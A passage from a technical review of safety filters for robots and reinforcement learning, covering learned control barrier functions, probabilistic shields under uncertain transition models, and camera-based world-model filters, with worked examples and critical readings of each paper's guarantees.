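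Robey and colleagues checked every condition in a test with two state variables. The system was safe whenever both coordinates were at most 1, but the learned safe set was a ring with an inner radius of about 0.23 and an outer radius of 0.4. Trajectories that started outside the ring moved into it. Robey and colleagues present this as a sign of robustness, but it also shows that the filter overrode safe motion.

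Even the centre of the ring counted as unsafe, because the boundary layer also runs around the inside. The remedy is to leave out the inner boundary samples, since a machine in the middle cannot reach the failure set without first crossing the ring, where the filter can intervene.

The second test involved two simulated aircraft that had to stay at least 0.5 units apart. One set of demonstrations came from 400 runs of a controller with a hand-derived barrier, and the other from people steering both aircraft in a browser game. A small neural network trained on either set maintained that distance for every starting position tried. The learned barriers were somewhat more cautious than the hand-derived one, which let the aircraft pass closer together. The unsafe samples came from the known minimum distance, so the method did not have to discover the constraint. Robey and colleagues report the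 full check of the theorem's conditions only for the two-variable system.

### Allowing for imperfect measurements

*Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations* (Lindemann, Robey and colleagues, 2021) extends the approach to machines that must estimate their state from sensors. The engineer supplies a model of the dynamics, a model that converts measurements to states, and a bound on the error of each. The conditions on sample density and smoothness include these bounds. Lindemann and colleagues tested the method in the CARLA driving simulator, where the controller worked from camera images.

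Suppose a camera places the robot at 6 metres along the corridor, with an error of up to 0.2 metres, and the robot may move up to 0.1 metres per second faster than commanded. The robot could be at 6.2 metres, so with the edge at 7.5 metres the highest safe command is 7.5 − 6.2 − 0.1 = 1.2 metres per second. With the edge at 6.16 metres, the highest safe command is −0.14 metres per second, so the robot has to back away.

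These are worst-case bounds on sensor and motion errors. They add no information about where the edge is, and they stop protecting the robot if an error exceeds its bound.

### Inferring the constraint before training the barrier

If the designer knows what the expert was trying to do, treating everything outside the demonstrated region as unsafe ignores useful information. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (Yang and Sibai, 2025) assumes a known task policy that ignores safety, and an expert who follows it except where safety requires a detour. States that the task policy would visit but the expert avoids are then probably unsafe.

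Each round of their method has four steps:

1. Simulate the unfiltered task policy and label the states it visits with the current constraint.
2. Train a neural barrier on the labels, with penalties for breaking conditions much like those in step 3 of the earlier method.
3. Run the task policy behind this barrier.
4. Retrain the constraint, a classifier, to tell the states from this run apart from the expert's.

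This method is inverse constraint learning with a filtered policy as the learner, so it needs no separate reinforcement learning. Qadri and colleagues proved that, in the ideal case, the learned constraint is the backward reachable tube. To save time, Yang and Sibai usually trained the barrier only in the last round. In earlier rounds, they searched a grid of actions for those whose next state satisfied the constraint and chose the one nearest to the proposed action.

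They compared the result with the barrier of Lindemann and colleagues and with one trained on the true safety labels. Each cell gives the percentage of runs that ended in a collision (or, for the pendulum, entered the failure set), then the percentage that reached the goal:

| Task | Lindemann and colleagues | Yang and Sibai | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot with speed control | 0 / 9.8 | 0 / 80.6 | 0 / 86.2 |
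| Inverted pendulum | 5.0 / 95.0 | 0.2 / 99.8 | 0.6 / 99.4 |
| Car with fixed speed | 69.3 / 6.4 | 1.8 / 97.6 | 0.3 / 99.6 |
| Quadrotor | 75.0 / 0 | 17.1 / 77.2 | 1.5 / 98.0 |

With the older barrier, shown in the first row, the robot never collided but seldom finished. This barrier finds the boundary of the data with a nearest-neighbour rule and treats expert states on that boundary as unsafe. On the pendulum, the rule mislabelled states near the goal. A third method treats states as unsafe if they result from actions the expert would be unlikely to take. Its collision rate was 2.8 per cent on the pendulum and 65.7 per cent on the quadrotor.

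The comparison favours the new method in two ways. It is given the task policy, which the method of Lindemann and colleagues does not use. The demonstrations also came from that task policy run through a barrier filter, so the expert behaved exactly as the method assumes. Yang and Sibai say that other experts would also work, but that an expert who departs from the task policy for reasons unrelated to safety would make the learned constraint too large. Even with their ideal expert, the filter treated places far from the obstacle as forbidden because the demonstrations didn't cover them.

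Training the barrier in every round reduced the quadrotor's collisions from 17.1 to 9.3 per cent and increased training time by about a quarter. Yang and Sibai also tested a filter without a barrier, which used the grid search to make a one-step check against the learned constraint, and the quadrotor collided in 32.1 per cent of runs. A grid with nine times as many actions reduced this to 24.2 per cent but took about seven times as long to run as the barrier filter. At least for the quadrotor, the barrier was clearly better than the one-step check.

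The method has no formal guarantee, and the results depend heavily on the threshold that separates safe labels from unsafe ones. The best values ranged from 0.3 to 0.6 across the four tasks. Yang and Sibai suggest choosing the threshold on validation data, but counting collisions there requires a way to recognise them, which safe demonstrations do not provide.

Vishwakarma, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation*, need only the expert's states, not the actions. They train a classifier to tell the expert from a learner, but constrain its score for a move from state s to s′ to the form h(s′) − h(s) + α(h(s)), which is used in the discrete-time barrier condition. The barrier h then guides the learner's training or planning instead of overriding its actions.

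In 20 trials with a small real car among obstacles, a planner that used the barrier reached the goal 13 times and never collided. Without the barrier, the same planner collided 6 times and never reached the goal. Zero collisions in 20 trials is compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 14 per cent. Vishwakarma and colleagues warn that the barrier can suppress safe behaviour when the demonstrations cover only a few ways of doing the task. They leave an uncertainty-aware version to future work.

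### A posterior over the dynamics

All of these methods return a single barrier function h, and the filter treats its zero level set as the boundary of the safe set. Researchers have also used posteriors in barrier filters, but mostly to handle unknown dynamics under a constraint that the engineer supplies.

Dhiman, Khojasteh and colleagues (2020), in *Control Barriers in Bayesian Learning of System Dynamics*, learn both f and g with a Gaussian process while the machine is running. For any proposed action, the barrier condition's left side minus its right side then has a normal distribution with mean m(u) and standard deviation s(u). The filter requires

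m(u) − c · s(u) ≥ ζ,

where c = 2 corresponds to a probability of about 97.7 per cent and ζ is a small margin that keeps the action valid until the next update.

Suppose the edge is known to be at 7.5 metres, but the robot's true speed is k times the commanded speed u, where k has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1. Ignoring ζ, the condition at 6 metres is 1.5 − u − 2 × 0.1u ≥ 0, which limits u to 1.25 metres per second. The allowance for uncertainty, 2 × 0.1u, grows with the commanded speed. With several controls, this turns the quadratic program into a second-order cone program, which is slightly more complicated but still convex.

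The stated probability applies to the barrier condition during one interval between updates, not the whole run. The robot can also break the condition without leaving the safe set. If k is 1.3, for example, the robot approaches the edge faster than intended, but its speed still falls to zero there. An error in the position of the edge, however, takes the robot across it.

Brunke, Zhou and Schoellig (2022), in *Barrier Bayesian Linear Regression*, learn a single number instead of the full dynamics: the error δ in the predicted rate of change of h. They assume that δ never exceeds a known bound ρ. A nominal filter that relies on this bound alone keeps the machine in a smaller set, where h ≥ ρ. Bayesian linear regression on the last fraction of a second of data then gives an estimate of δ and its uncertainty. The estimate goes into the barrier condition as a correction,

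predicted rate of change + estimated δ − ρ ≥ −(an adjusted function of h).

The correction consists of functions of h that equal zero on the boundary, where h = 0, so a bad estimate cannot loosen the condition there.

The posterior standard deviation σ determines how much the filter relies on the correction, rather than appearing in the inequality as it does in the method of Dhiman and colleagues. The machine executes a weighted average of the nominal and learned filters' actions. The weight on the learned filter's action increases with ρ/(ρ + sσ), where s is a chosen number of standard deviations, so the nominal filter dominates when σ is large.

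Brunke and colleagues assume that the true error lies within s standard deviations "with high probability", but they don't state the probability. Their safety claim depends on ρ. They simulated a pendulum whose modelled mass was 4 per cent too low, with ρ set to 0.5. Because h is at most 1 in that test, the nominal filter's smaller set has half the area of the full safe set. The learned filter let the pendulum swing up to the true boundary without crossing it.

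### A posterior over the barrier itself

In *Bayesian Safety Guarantees for Port-Hamiltonian Systems with Learned Energy Functions*, Leung and Paré (2025) study a case closer to that of an uncertain safety boundary, because the value of h is unknown. A port-Hamiltonian model describes a machine by the energy it stores and how that energy moves between its parts. They assume that the engineer knows how the parts connect, how friction acts and how the controls affect the machine, but must learn the energy function from data.

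For a limit on position, their barrier is

h = φ − T/γ,

where φ is the distance to the limit, T is the kinetic energy and γ is a positive constant. If γ equals the braking force, T/γ is the stopping distance. Suppose the corridor robot can brake with a force of 20 newtons, and at its current speed the posterior for T has a mean of 20 joules and a standard deviation of 2. The mean stopping distance is 1 metre, but two standard deviations make it 1.2, so the filter has to treat the robot as 20 centimetres closer to the edge.

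The filter allows for error in both the energy function and the drift. It computes h with the least favourable energy in a credible band, which contains the true energy function with probability at least 1 − η₁. It then subtracts a margin that covers the error in the drift with probability at least 1 − η₂. Since the effect of the controls is known, neither allowance depends on the action, so the problem is still a quadratic program.

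If both allowances hold, the machine stays in the true safe set for all time. The posterior probability that it does so is at least 1 − (η₁ + η₂), or 90 per cent when each η is 0.05. As with a fixed constraint, this bound applies to the whole run, because one unknown energy function governs every step. Leung and Paré also show a less cautious setting with both η values at 0.5, where the bound is zero.

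The filter was tested on a simulated mass and spring with limits on position and energy, in repeated trials with 20 noisy observations each. Violations became more frequent as η₁ + η₂ increased, and η₁, which concerns the barrier, had a larger effect than η₂. The observed violation rate differed most from the bound when the sum was small, which is the range a cautious designer would choose. More training data reduced the violations.

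The same construction would work for a constraint learned from people. In the corridor, edges at 7 and 8 metres together have a posterior probability of 0.9. A filter that assumes the nearer edge, e = 7, allows 1 metre per second at 6 metres. If the dynamics are known perfectly, it keeps the robot safe forever with probability 0.9. Adding an allowance for dynamics error that fails with probability 0.05 would lower the guarantee to 0.85. However, none of these three papers takes its posterior from demonstrations, which would require further assumptions about how careful the expert was.

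### When the program has no solution

Within the region covered by Robey and colleagues' theorem, the program always has a solution, because the nearest expert's action satisfies the barrier condition. Subtracting a margin for uncertainty can remove that solution. With the camera error described above and the edge at 6.16 metres, the filter required the robot to back away at 0.14 metres per second. A robot with no reverse gear has no action that satisfies the condition, and the best it can do is stand still. The program returns that action only if the designer has added it as a fallback.

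Two barriers can also conflict. If the robot must back away from an edge at 0.14 metres per second, but a second barrier for someone walking behind it limits reversing to 0.1, the robot cannot satisfy both. Wider margins make such conflicts more likely, so a filter with little data may have no permitted actions when its learned constraints are most uncertain.

Leung and Paré assume that the program has a solution in every state and that the solution varies smoothly, so their 90 per cent figure does not apply in states where the program has no solution. Brunke and colleagues assume that some control can keep the nominal model in the smaller set, and their method returns the system to that set when the learned correction is too uncertain. This fallback is unavailable if ρ is so large that the smaller set is empty.

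Dhiman and colleagues treat the lack of a solution as an alarm that can prompt a person to take over or trigger a request for more data to reduce the uncertainty. They note that their program is a conservative approximation, so a safe action may exist even when the program has no solution. Lowering c until a solution appears would keep the machine moving but raise the risk, as repeatedly reducing β does in the filter for slippery ground. An alarm helps only if the machine can wait for a response. The corridor robot can stand still, but an aircraft needs a backup policy already known to be safe, such as a holding pattern.

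## Probabilistic shields on learned transition models

A control barrier filter suits machines that move smoothly and can slow down as they approach a safety boundary. When a wheel may slip or another driver may turn without warning, the same action may or may not lead to failure. For these cases, a probabilistic shield calculates the probability that the machine will later reach the failure set from each state and action.

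### From certain to probabilistic shields

In 2017, Alshiekh and colleagues built shields that allow no risk. They treated safety as a game in which the environment moves, the system responds, and the system loses if it ever enters the failure set. An algorithm finds every state from which the system can avoid losing, whatever the environment does, and the shield allows only actions that keep the system in those states. The model of the environment can be crude, as long as it includes everything the real environment might do.

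The game ignores probabilities, so a one-in-a-million slip counts as much as a likely one, and the shield may block most actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen and colleagues, 2018) instead used a Markov decision process, in which each outcome has a probability. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) explains that the resulting shield blocks an action if its risk exceeds a set multiple of the safest available action's risk. If the multiple is 2 and the safest action has a risk of 0.01, the shield blocks any action with a risk above 0.02.

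Other shields use a fixed risk threshold. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, describe an example shield that looks 15 steps ahead and blocks any action with a risk above 0.05.

### The recursion

Let F_h(s) be the lowest achievable probability of reaching the failure set from state s within h steps. It is 1 for states in the failure set. For all other states, F₀(s) = 0 and

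risk_h(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · F_{h−1}(s′)

F_h(s) = the smallest risk_h(s, a) over all actions a,

where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. The computer starts with h = 1 and works up to the chosen horizon.

Suppose a robot stands at the top of a wet ramp. If it drives down, it falls with probability 0.02, skids onto a ledge with probability 0.10 and otherwise reaches the bottom, where it is safe. On the ledge, even the best action leads to a fall with probability 0.2. The risk of driving down is 0.02 + 0.10 × 0.2 = 0.04, so a shield with a threshold of 0.05 allows it. If the probability of falling from the ledge were 0.4, the total risk would be 0.06 and the shield would block the action, although the chance of falling on the next step is 0.02 in both cases.

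Pranger and Könighofer's software does this calculation once, before training, and stores the results. During training, the shield looks up the current state and masks the actions whose risk is above the threshold. If every action is above it, the shield allows only the least risky ones. The machine can then keep moving, but at a higher risk than the designer chose.

### From a mask to a risk budget

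The shield calculates the risk of an action as if the machine will behave as safely as possible afterwards, but a task policy that pursues reward may not. Suppose a robot passes 20 ramps in a row, and at each one it can take a risk-free detour or drive down with a 4 per cent chance of falling. The shield allows every descent because the robot could take the detour at all the later ramps. A robot that drives down all 20 has a 56 per cent chance of falling (1 − 0.96²⁰).

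Heck and colleagues prove that no shield can both limit the total risk and leave every safe policy unchanged. In their example, chance sends the machine to one of two places, each offering a safe action and a fatal one. The total risk may be at most 0.5, so the example works only if the two places are equally likely. A policy that takes the fatal action in only one place meets the limit, but a policy that takes it in both always fails. The shield observes only the place the machine reaches, not what the policy would have done in the other.

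*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) solves this by making the policy set its risk limits in advance. The shield keeps a violation budget, the probability of failure the policy is still allowed. With each action, the policy also assigns a budget to every possible next state. Each budget must be at least the lowest failure probability achievable from that state, and their average, weighted by the transition probabilities, must not exceed the current budget. In Heck and colleagues' example, the policy can assign a budget of 1 to one place and 0 to the other, so it can take the fatal action in only one of them.

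Suppose the robot starts the 20 ramps with a budget of 0.05. The first descent uses 0.04, and the remaining budget y must satisfy 0.04 + 0.96y ≤ 0.05, so y is at most about 0.0104. That isn't enough for a second descent, but the shield restricts the probabilities of actions rather than single actions, so the robot may drive down the second ramp with a probability of up to 0.0104/0.04, or 26 per cent. If it uses that full probability, it has to take detours after that, and its total risk is exactly 0.05.

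*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) proved a strict limit on total risk when the engineer knows the transition probabilities. *Robust Shielding* extends this result to probabilities the engineer must estimate.

### How many trials make an action acceptable

On a simpler ramp with no ledge, the robot either falls or gets down safely. It falls in 4 of 200 trials, so the estimated risk is 0.02. A shield that uses this estimate with a threshold of 0.05 allows the descent.

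The true risk could be higher. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound that holds for any true failure rate, gives a 95 per cent interval with a margin of

√(ln(2/0.05) / 2n),

where n is the number of trials. For 200 trials the margin is about 0.096, so the interval reaches 0.12 and a shield that uses its upper end refuses the descent. To narrow the margin to 0.03, the engineer needs about 2,050 trials.

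Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues use the Clopper-Pearson interval, which comes from the exact binomial distribution and is much tighter when failures are rare. The table assumes that 2 per cent of trials continue to fail:

| Trials | Falls | Upper end, Hoeffding | Upper end, Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4 | 0.116 (refuses) | 0.0504 (refuses) |
| 250 | 5 | 0.106 (refuses) | 0.046 (allows) |
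| 2,050 | 41 | 0.050 (allows) | 0.027 (allows) |

Each of these intervals has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong. An engineer who wants 95 per cent confidence that all the intervals in a model with 1,000 transitions are right can divide the 5 per cent equally among them. With Hoeffding's inequality, a margin of 0.03 then takes about 5,900 trials of each action instead of 2,050.

An outcome that never occurred in the trials may still be possible. The engineer must either know which transitions can occur or assume a minimum probability for every transition that exists. If that minimum is 0.01 and an action leads to the same state in every trial, it takes 368 trials to rule out any other outcome with 95 per cent confidence.

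About 41 of the 2,050 descents end in a fall, which is acceptable in a simulator but probably not with a real robot. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues assume a simulator that can try every action in every state. Without one, the shield blocks the ramp after 200 trials and the robot gathers no more data on it, just as the corridor robot's belief about 6.5 metres never changed.

A shield could instead learn while it runs, as in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues, 2026). The engineer supplies an initial safe region and a list of features that link the transition probabilities of different states, so data from safe states can certify others. Their theorem assumes a region fixed in advance and separate data for each stage of the recursion, and they acknowledge that it does not automatically cover a shield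 that keeps reusing the same data to enlarge its region.

### The worst model that fits the data

*Robust Shielding* puts the intervals into the recursion. For each action, it looks for the transition probabilities that fit the intervals, add up to 1 and give the highest risk. It then takes the action for which this worst case is lowest:

F(s) = min over actions of (max over allowed P of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · F(s′)),

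with F(s) = 1 in the failure set. This version has no time limit.

On the ramp with the ledge, suppose 200 trials produced 4 falls, 20 skids and 176 clean descents. With the Hoeffding margin, the probability of a fall could be as high as 0.116 and that of a clean descent as low as 0.784, which leaves a probability of 0.100 for the ledge. If the risk on the ledge is known to be 0.2, the worst-case risk of the descent is 0.116 + 0.100 × 0.2 = 0.136, compared with 0.04 for the point estimates.

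Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues prove that if the true probabilities lie within the intervals, every policy that follows the shield's rules keeps its total risk within the limit during and after training. With 95 per cent confidence and a risk limit of 5 per cent, there is at most a 5 per cent chance that the true probabilities lie outside the intervals. If they lie inside, at most 5 per cent of runs fail. As data accumulate and the intervals narrow, the shield permits more, and under further conditions the best permitted policy approaches the best safe one.

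The shield is more cautious than necessary when one cause affects many states. Suppose ten ramps have the same surface and the robot falls in 4 of 200 trials on each. Pooling the trials gives 40 falls in 2,000, for which the upper end of the Clopper-Pearson interval is about 0.027. The shield treats each ramp separately, so it uses an upper bound of 0.0504 for each and allows for all ten being that slippery at once. Accounting for such dependencies between states makes the worst-case calculation NP-hard in general.

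### Experiments, and why point estimates failed

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues tested a shield on two versions of each of three simulated tasks. In one, Pacman collects coins on a 7 × 10 map while a ghost chases him, and he may be caught in at most 5 per cent of runs. In a harder version, one move in ten goes astray and the limit is 50 per cent. The map's 28 free cells allow up to 2²⁸ arrangements of coins, but coins don't affect safety, so the shield uses a smaller model of 4,624 states that includes only the positions and directions of Pacman and the ghost. The other tasks were a grid with bombs and a media player that had to limit its use of a fast connection.

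The researchers compared four shields, with 10 to 20,000 samples for each state and action. One used the true probabilities, one used point estimates, and two used intervals, one with information about which transitions were possible and one without. Both interval shields met the required safety level wherever the researchers could build them. As the samples increased, the rewards rose and came close to those of the shield that used the true probabilities.

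With few samples, the researchers sometimes could not build an interval shield. In the harder Pacman task, the intervals were so wide that even the most cautious policy exceeded the risk limit in the worst case.

The shield with point estimates often earned high rewards but frequently broke the safety limit when it had a small or moderate number of samples. In a large sample, a point estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, but a shield that looks for the safest action tends to pick one whose risk is underestimated. Suppose a state offers five actions that each fail 10 per cent of the time, and the engineer has 10 trials of each. Each action has a 35 per cent chance of showing no failures, so there is an 88 per cent chance that at least one of the five shows none. If one does, the shield treats the state as risk-free, and the recursion carries this error to every state that leads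 there.

The safety results are less precise than the theorem. Each evaluation used 15 runs, repeated for three random seeds, and a policy that fails 10 per cent of the time has about a one in five chance of completing 15 runs without a failure. The shield with point estimates failed frequently, which is more informative, because a policy within a 5 per cent limit would seldom fail that often.

### The failure set is still given

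All of these shields treat the transition probabilities as uncertain and the failure set as known. For the Pacman shield, an engineer specified that meeting the ghost is a failure, and the 20,000 samples per action were used only to estimate how the ghost moves. The corridor robot has the opposite problem, since it moves exactly as commanded but the location of the edge is unknown.

A shield can represent an unknown constraint with a hidden variable whose value identifies the true candidate. Raskin and Sankur (2014), in *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes*, defined a suitable model, in which several sets of transition probabilities share the same states and actions. One set, unknown to the machine, is true and stays fixed. An unknown edge can be included by adding a state called "violated". A move to 6.5 metres then leads to "violated" in the version with the edge at 6 metres,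 and to 6.5 metres in the versions with the edge at 7 or 8 metres.

If the robot then reaches 6.5 metres, it can rule out the edge at 6 and update the other probabilities as before. This works only if the robot notices violations. If it could cross the edge without noticing, it would learn nothing from reaching 6.5 metres, and the model would also need hidden states. *Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2025) covers that case, with an extra variable for the environment.

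Entering a 0.1 chance of failure at 6.5 metres in an ordinary transition model would be wrong, because the model would sample a new edge location at every step and the risk would accumulate as it does with wind gusts. An interval from 0 to 1 would also be wrong, because the worst-case risk would still be 1 even after the robot had stood there safely.

### Averaging over constraints or guarding against the worst

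*Multi-Environment MDPs with Prior and Universal Semantics* (Bordais and Raskin, 2026) compares two ways of judging a policy when the true environment is hidden, by its average probability of success under a prior over the environments and by its probability of success in the worst environment.

The choice can change which action is best. Suppose a robot has to swerve left or right. The right side is forbidden with probability 0.9, and the left side is forbidden with probability 0.1.

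| Policy | Average risk | Worst-case risk |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.1 | 1 |
| Right | 0.9 | 1 |
| Toss a fair coin | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With a risk limit of 0.2, a shield that uses average risk ranks left as the safest option and allows it. A shield that uses worst-case risk ranks the coin toss as safest, even though it is five times as risky as left if the prior is correct, and blocks all three options.

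Bordais and Raskin prove that the best worst-case result equals the best average result under the least favourable prior. Here that prior gives each side a probability of 0.5, so every policy has an average risk of 0.5. A worst-case shield therefore behaves as if the demonstrations or stop signals had provided no evidence about which candidate is more likely. That is reasonable if the engineer distrusts the prior, but it discards most of the information in a constraint posterior.

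The two approaches agree when the designer accepts no risk and the prior gives every candidate some probability. *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* (2025) shows that such a shield can allow any action that is safe in every environment still possible. The worst-case filter in the corridor did this when it moved its limit from 6 to 7 metres. The algorithm's time bound doubles with each additional candidate, which is manageable for three possible edges, but 20 candidates multiply it by about a million.

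*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) also infers hidden quantities while the machine runs, but those quantities describe how the machine moves rather than what it must avoid.

### ProSh: a learned cost critic and a risk budget

*PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) presents ProSh, which needs no transition model. The environment returns a cost after each action, and the limit applies to the expected discounted total cost of a run. A neural network called the backup critic learns to estimate the lowest expected future cost after each action.

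The shield again keeps a budget. If the task policy's choice would exceed it, the shield mixes in the action that the critic considers safest. Ignoring discounting, the safest action gets the weight

λ = (t − x) / (t − q),

where t is the expected cost of the task policy's choice, q is that of the safest action and x is the remaining budget. With t = 8, q = 2 and x = 5, λ is 0.5, so the shield uses each choice half the time and the expected cost is 5. If the critic is wrong and the safest action really costs 6, the expected cost is 7 and the machine exceeds its budget.

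Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli prove that the expected cost exceeds the initial budget by at most 2Δ/(1 − γ), where Δ is the critic's largest error for any state and action and γ is the discount factor for costs. With γ = 0.99 and an error of 0.1, the expected cost could exceed the budget by as much as 20. The budget was only 10 in four of their six tests, so a useful guarantee would need a very accurate critic. Unlike the intervals in *Robust Shielding*, the bound can't be used to estimate how large the error is likely to be after a given number of trials. The critic also tends to be least accurate early in training, and the authors propose future work on a safety margin that adapts to its accuracy.

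The tests used simulated robots from the Safety Gymnasium benchmark, with three random seeds. On two running tasks, ProSh stayed below the cost limit throughout, and on two circling tasks it did so after a short initial period. On the two tasks where a robot had to reach a goal among hazards, its average cost stayed below the limit, but the spread across runs extended above it. PPO-Saute was the only method that was always safe on those two tasks, but it earned very little reward. CPO and FOCOPS were less safe than ProSh but earned more reward on both.

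ProSh comes closer than the other shields to learning the constraint, since nobody has to write down the failure set. But it learns where costs occur by incurring them, and a limit on average cost allows some violations. ProSh may therefore suit a robot that sometimes drives too fast, but not one that could fall down a stairwell.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) trains a critic to estimate the probability that a whole manoeuvre, rather than one action, will finish safely. The critic learns from a shield that looks only one step ahead, which requires no complete model of the environment. In simulated city navigation, training was considerably safer than with the one-step shield, and the agent performed the task equally well.

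### Recovery with a Gaussian process model of the dynamics

Finite models become impractical for machines with many continuous state variables. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) avoids finite models by checking only whether the machine could still recover after the proposed action. It uses a Gaussian process to model how the machine moves, whereas GoOSE uses one to model the constraint.

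The engineer supplies the failure set, a simple backup policy and a set of states in which that policy can keep the machine forever. At each step, the shield does the following:

1. It predicts the result of the proposed action, followed by up to N steps of the backup policy.
2. It draws an ellipsoid around each predicted state to allow for noise and for the model's own uncertainty.
3. It passes the action if every ellipsoid avoids the failure set and the last one lies entirely within the backup policy's set. Otherwise, the backup policy acts.

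Each check may fail with a small probability ε_t, and the risk for the whole run is at most the sum of these probabilities. For example, if ε_t = 0.0001 at each of 1,000 steps, the risk is at most 0.1. The theorem also requires the Gaussian process to be well calibrated and the predicted states to be approximately normally distributed.

By the end of training, the shield had no violations on any of ten simulated tasks, averaged over five training runs. Two common methods that only limit expected cost had violations on most of the tasks. The shield allowed some violations early in training because the Gaussian process was not yet well calibrated. The guarantee does not cover this period, when the model has the least data, whereas *Robust Shielding* collects its data before the shield is used.

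The most complex test was a simulated hopping robot with 11 observed variables. With the shield, the robot stayed safe and earned the full 1,000 points for staying upright, but the shield intervened at every step, so the backup policy chose every action. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute such limits to the quality of the backup policy and the size of the set in which it is known to be safe, which a better model of the dynamics would not enlarge by itself.

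## Camera-based filters built on world models

Most of the filters described so far work with a short list of numbers, such as a robot's position and speed. Such a list is hard to write for an open bag of sweets that a robot arm is about to lift. Spills are easy to see in a photograph, but it is hard to specify which arm movements will cause them. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) presents LatentSafe, a filter for such cases that learns both the constraint and the effects of actions from camera images.

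### A world model and a failure classifier

A world model has an encoder and a predictor. The encoder compresses each new image and the model's last prediction into a list of numbers z, called the latent state. The predictor takes z and an action and returns the next latent state. It can also run on its own output for many steps without new images, and researchers call such a run imagined.

For the bag of sweets, Nakamura and colleagues trained the model on 1,300 recordings. In 1,000 of them the arm moved at random, in 150 it lifted the bag without spilling, and in 150 it spilled sweets on the table. The researchers then labelled the images that showed a spill and trained a small network, ℓ(z), to return a positive number for safe images and a negative one for failures. The failure set is the set of latent states where ℓ(z) is negative.

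The labels mark only visible failures, so the classifier detects the spill but not the sharp pull that made it inevitable. In a simulated test, the arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking them over. In one failed attempt, the classifier did not flag a failure until step 28, when the red blocks had already fallen.

### A safety value that keeps the worst moment

To look ahead, LatentSafe computes the safety value from the start of this report on latent states. The value satisfies

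V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max over actions of V(z′)},

where z′ is the predicted next latent state. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up rewards, so a good moment can make up for a bad one. Here the minimum keeps the worst moment of the trajectory, whatever happens before or after it.

Suppose ℓ is 0.8 now. A sharp pull leads to a state with ℓ = 0.5, from which every continuation ends in a spill with ℓ = −0.2. A slow lift leads to a state with ℓ = 0.6 and then to states with ℓ = 0.7. The value after the sharp pull is min(0.5, −0.2) = −0.2, and the value after the slow lift is min(0.6, 0.7) = 0.6. The current state therefore has a value of 0.6 and is safe, but only if the arm lifts slowly. A filter that checked only ℓ would allow the sharp pull, because the next state has ℓ = 0.5.

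A latent state can contain hundreds of numbers or more, far too many for an exact calculation, so a neural network learns V by reinforcement learning inside the world model. To make the learning converge, the researchers add a discount factor:

V(z) = (1 − γ)ℓ(z) + γ min{ℓ(z), max over actions of V(z′)}.

Discounting can make V positive even when a distant failure is unavoidable. Suppose ℓ stays at 0.5 until an unavoidable failure at −0.2. With γ = 0.9, V is negative three steps before the failure but positive four steps before it, so the filter would detect the danger only in the last three steps. With γ = 0.9999, V is already negative more than 3,000 steps before the failure.

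The same training produces the backup policy, which chooses the action with the highest value. The switching rule is then

- if V(z′) > ε, execute the task policy's action;
- otherwise, execute the backup policy's action.

In theory ε could be 0, but Nakamura and colleagues set it to 0.4 in the block simulation and 0.3 on the real arm to leave room for errors.

In the failed attempt with the red blocks, V turned negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip. Over 50 simulated trials, the filter reduced failures from 36 to 20 per cent and raised successes from 64 to 80 per cent. A competing filter that estimates the probability of failure had a failure rate of 28 per cent at one risk limit. A stricter limit reduced this to 22 per cent, but the robot then left the task unfinished in 70 per cent of trials.

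For the real arm, the researchers deliberately trained a poor task policy on demonstrations with a sealed bag, so it learned to lift the bag by the wrong end. Over 15 runs, the filter reduced the number of spills by 63.6 per cent. In all but one of the runs where sweets still spilled, the arm lost less than 5 per cent of them.

### When the model has no data

A world model's predictions depend on the recordings used to train it. When Nakamura and colleagues left right turns out of the recordings for a simulated car, the filter was overly cautious and classified states as unsafe if only a right turn could save the car.

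Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, show the opposite mistake. They trained a world model on drives that never entered one of two forbidden regions. When they used it to predict a drive into that region, the imagined car jumped to a safe place. Because the recursion takes the maximum over actions, it tends to select actions whose danger the model underestimates, as the shields with point estimates did.

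UNISafe, the filter by Seo and colleagues, checks whether the model has enough data about the combination of the current latent state and the proposed action. Checking whether the predicted state looks familiar does not help, because the place the car jumped to was familiar.

UNISafe trains an ensemble of five or ten small networks to predict the next latent state. They all learn from the same recordings but start from different random weights, so they tend to agree where data are plentiful and disagree where data are scarce. Each network returns a bell curve with a mean and a spread. Wide curves in the same place indicate that the outcome is random, while curves in different places indicate a lack of data. To isolate the lack of data, UNISafe calculates

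u = H(average of the predicted distributions) − average of H(each predicted distribution),

where H is the Rényi entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. For two one-dimensional predictions with the same standard deviation, u is 0 if their means coincide, however wide the curves are. It is about 0.12 if the means are one standard deviation apart and about 0.68 if they are four apart.

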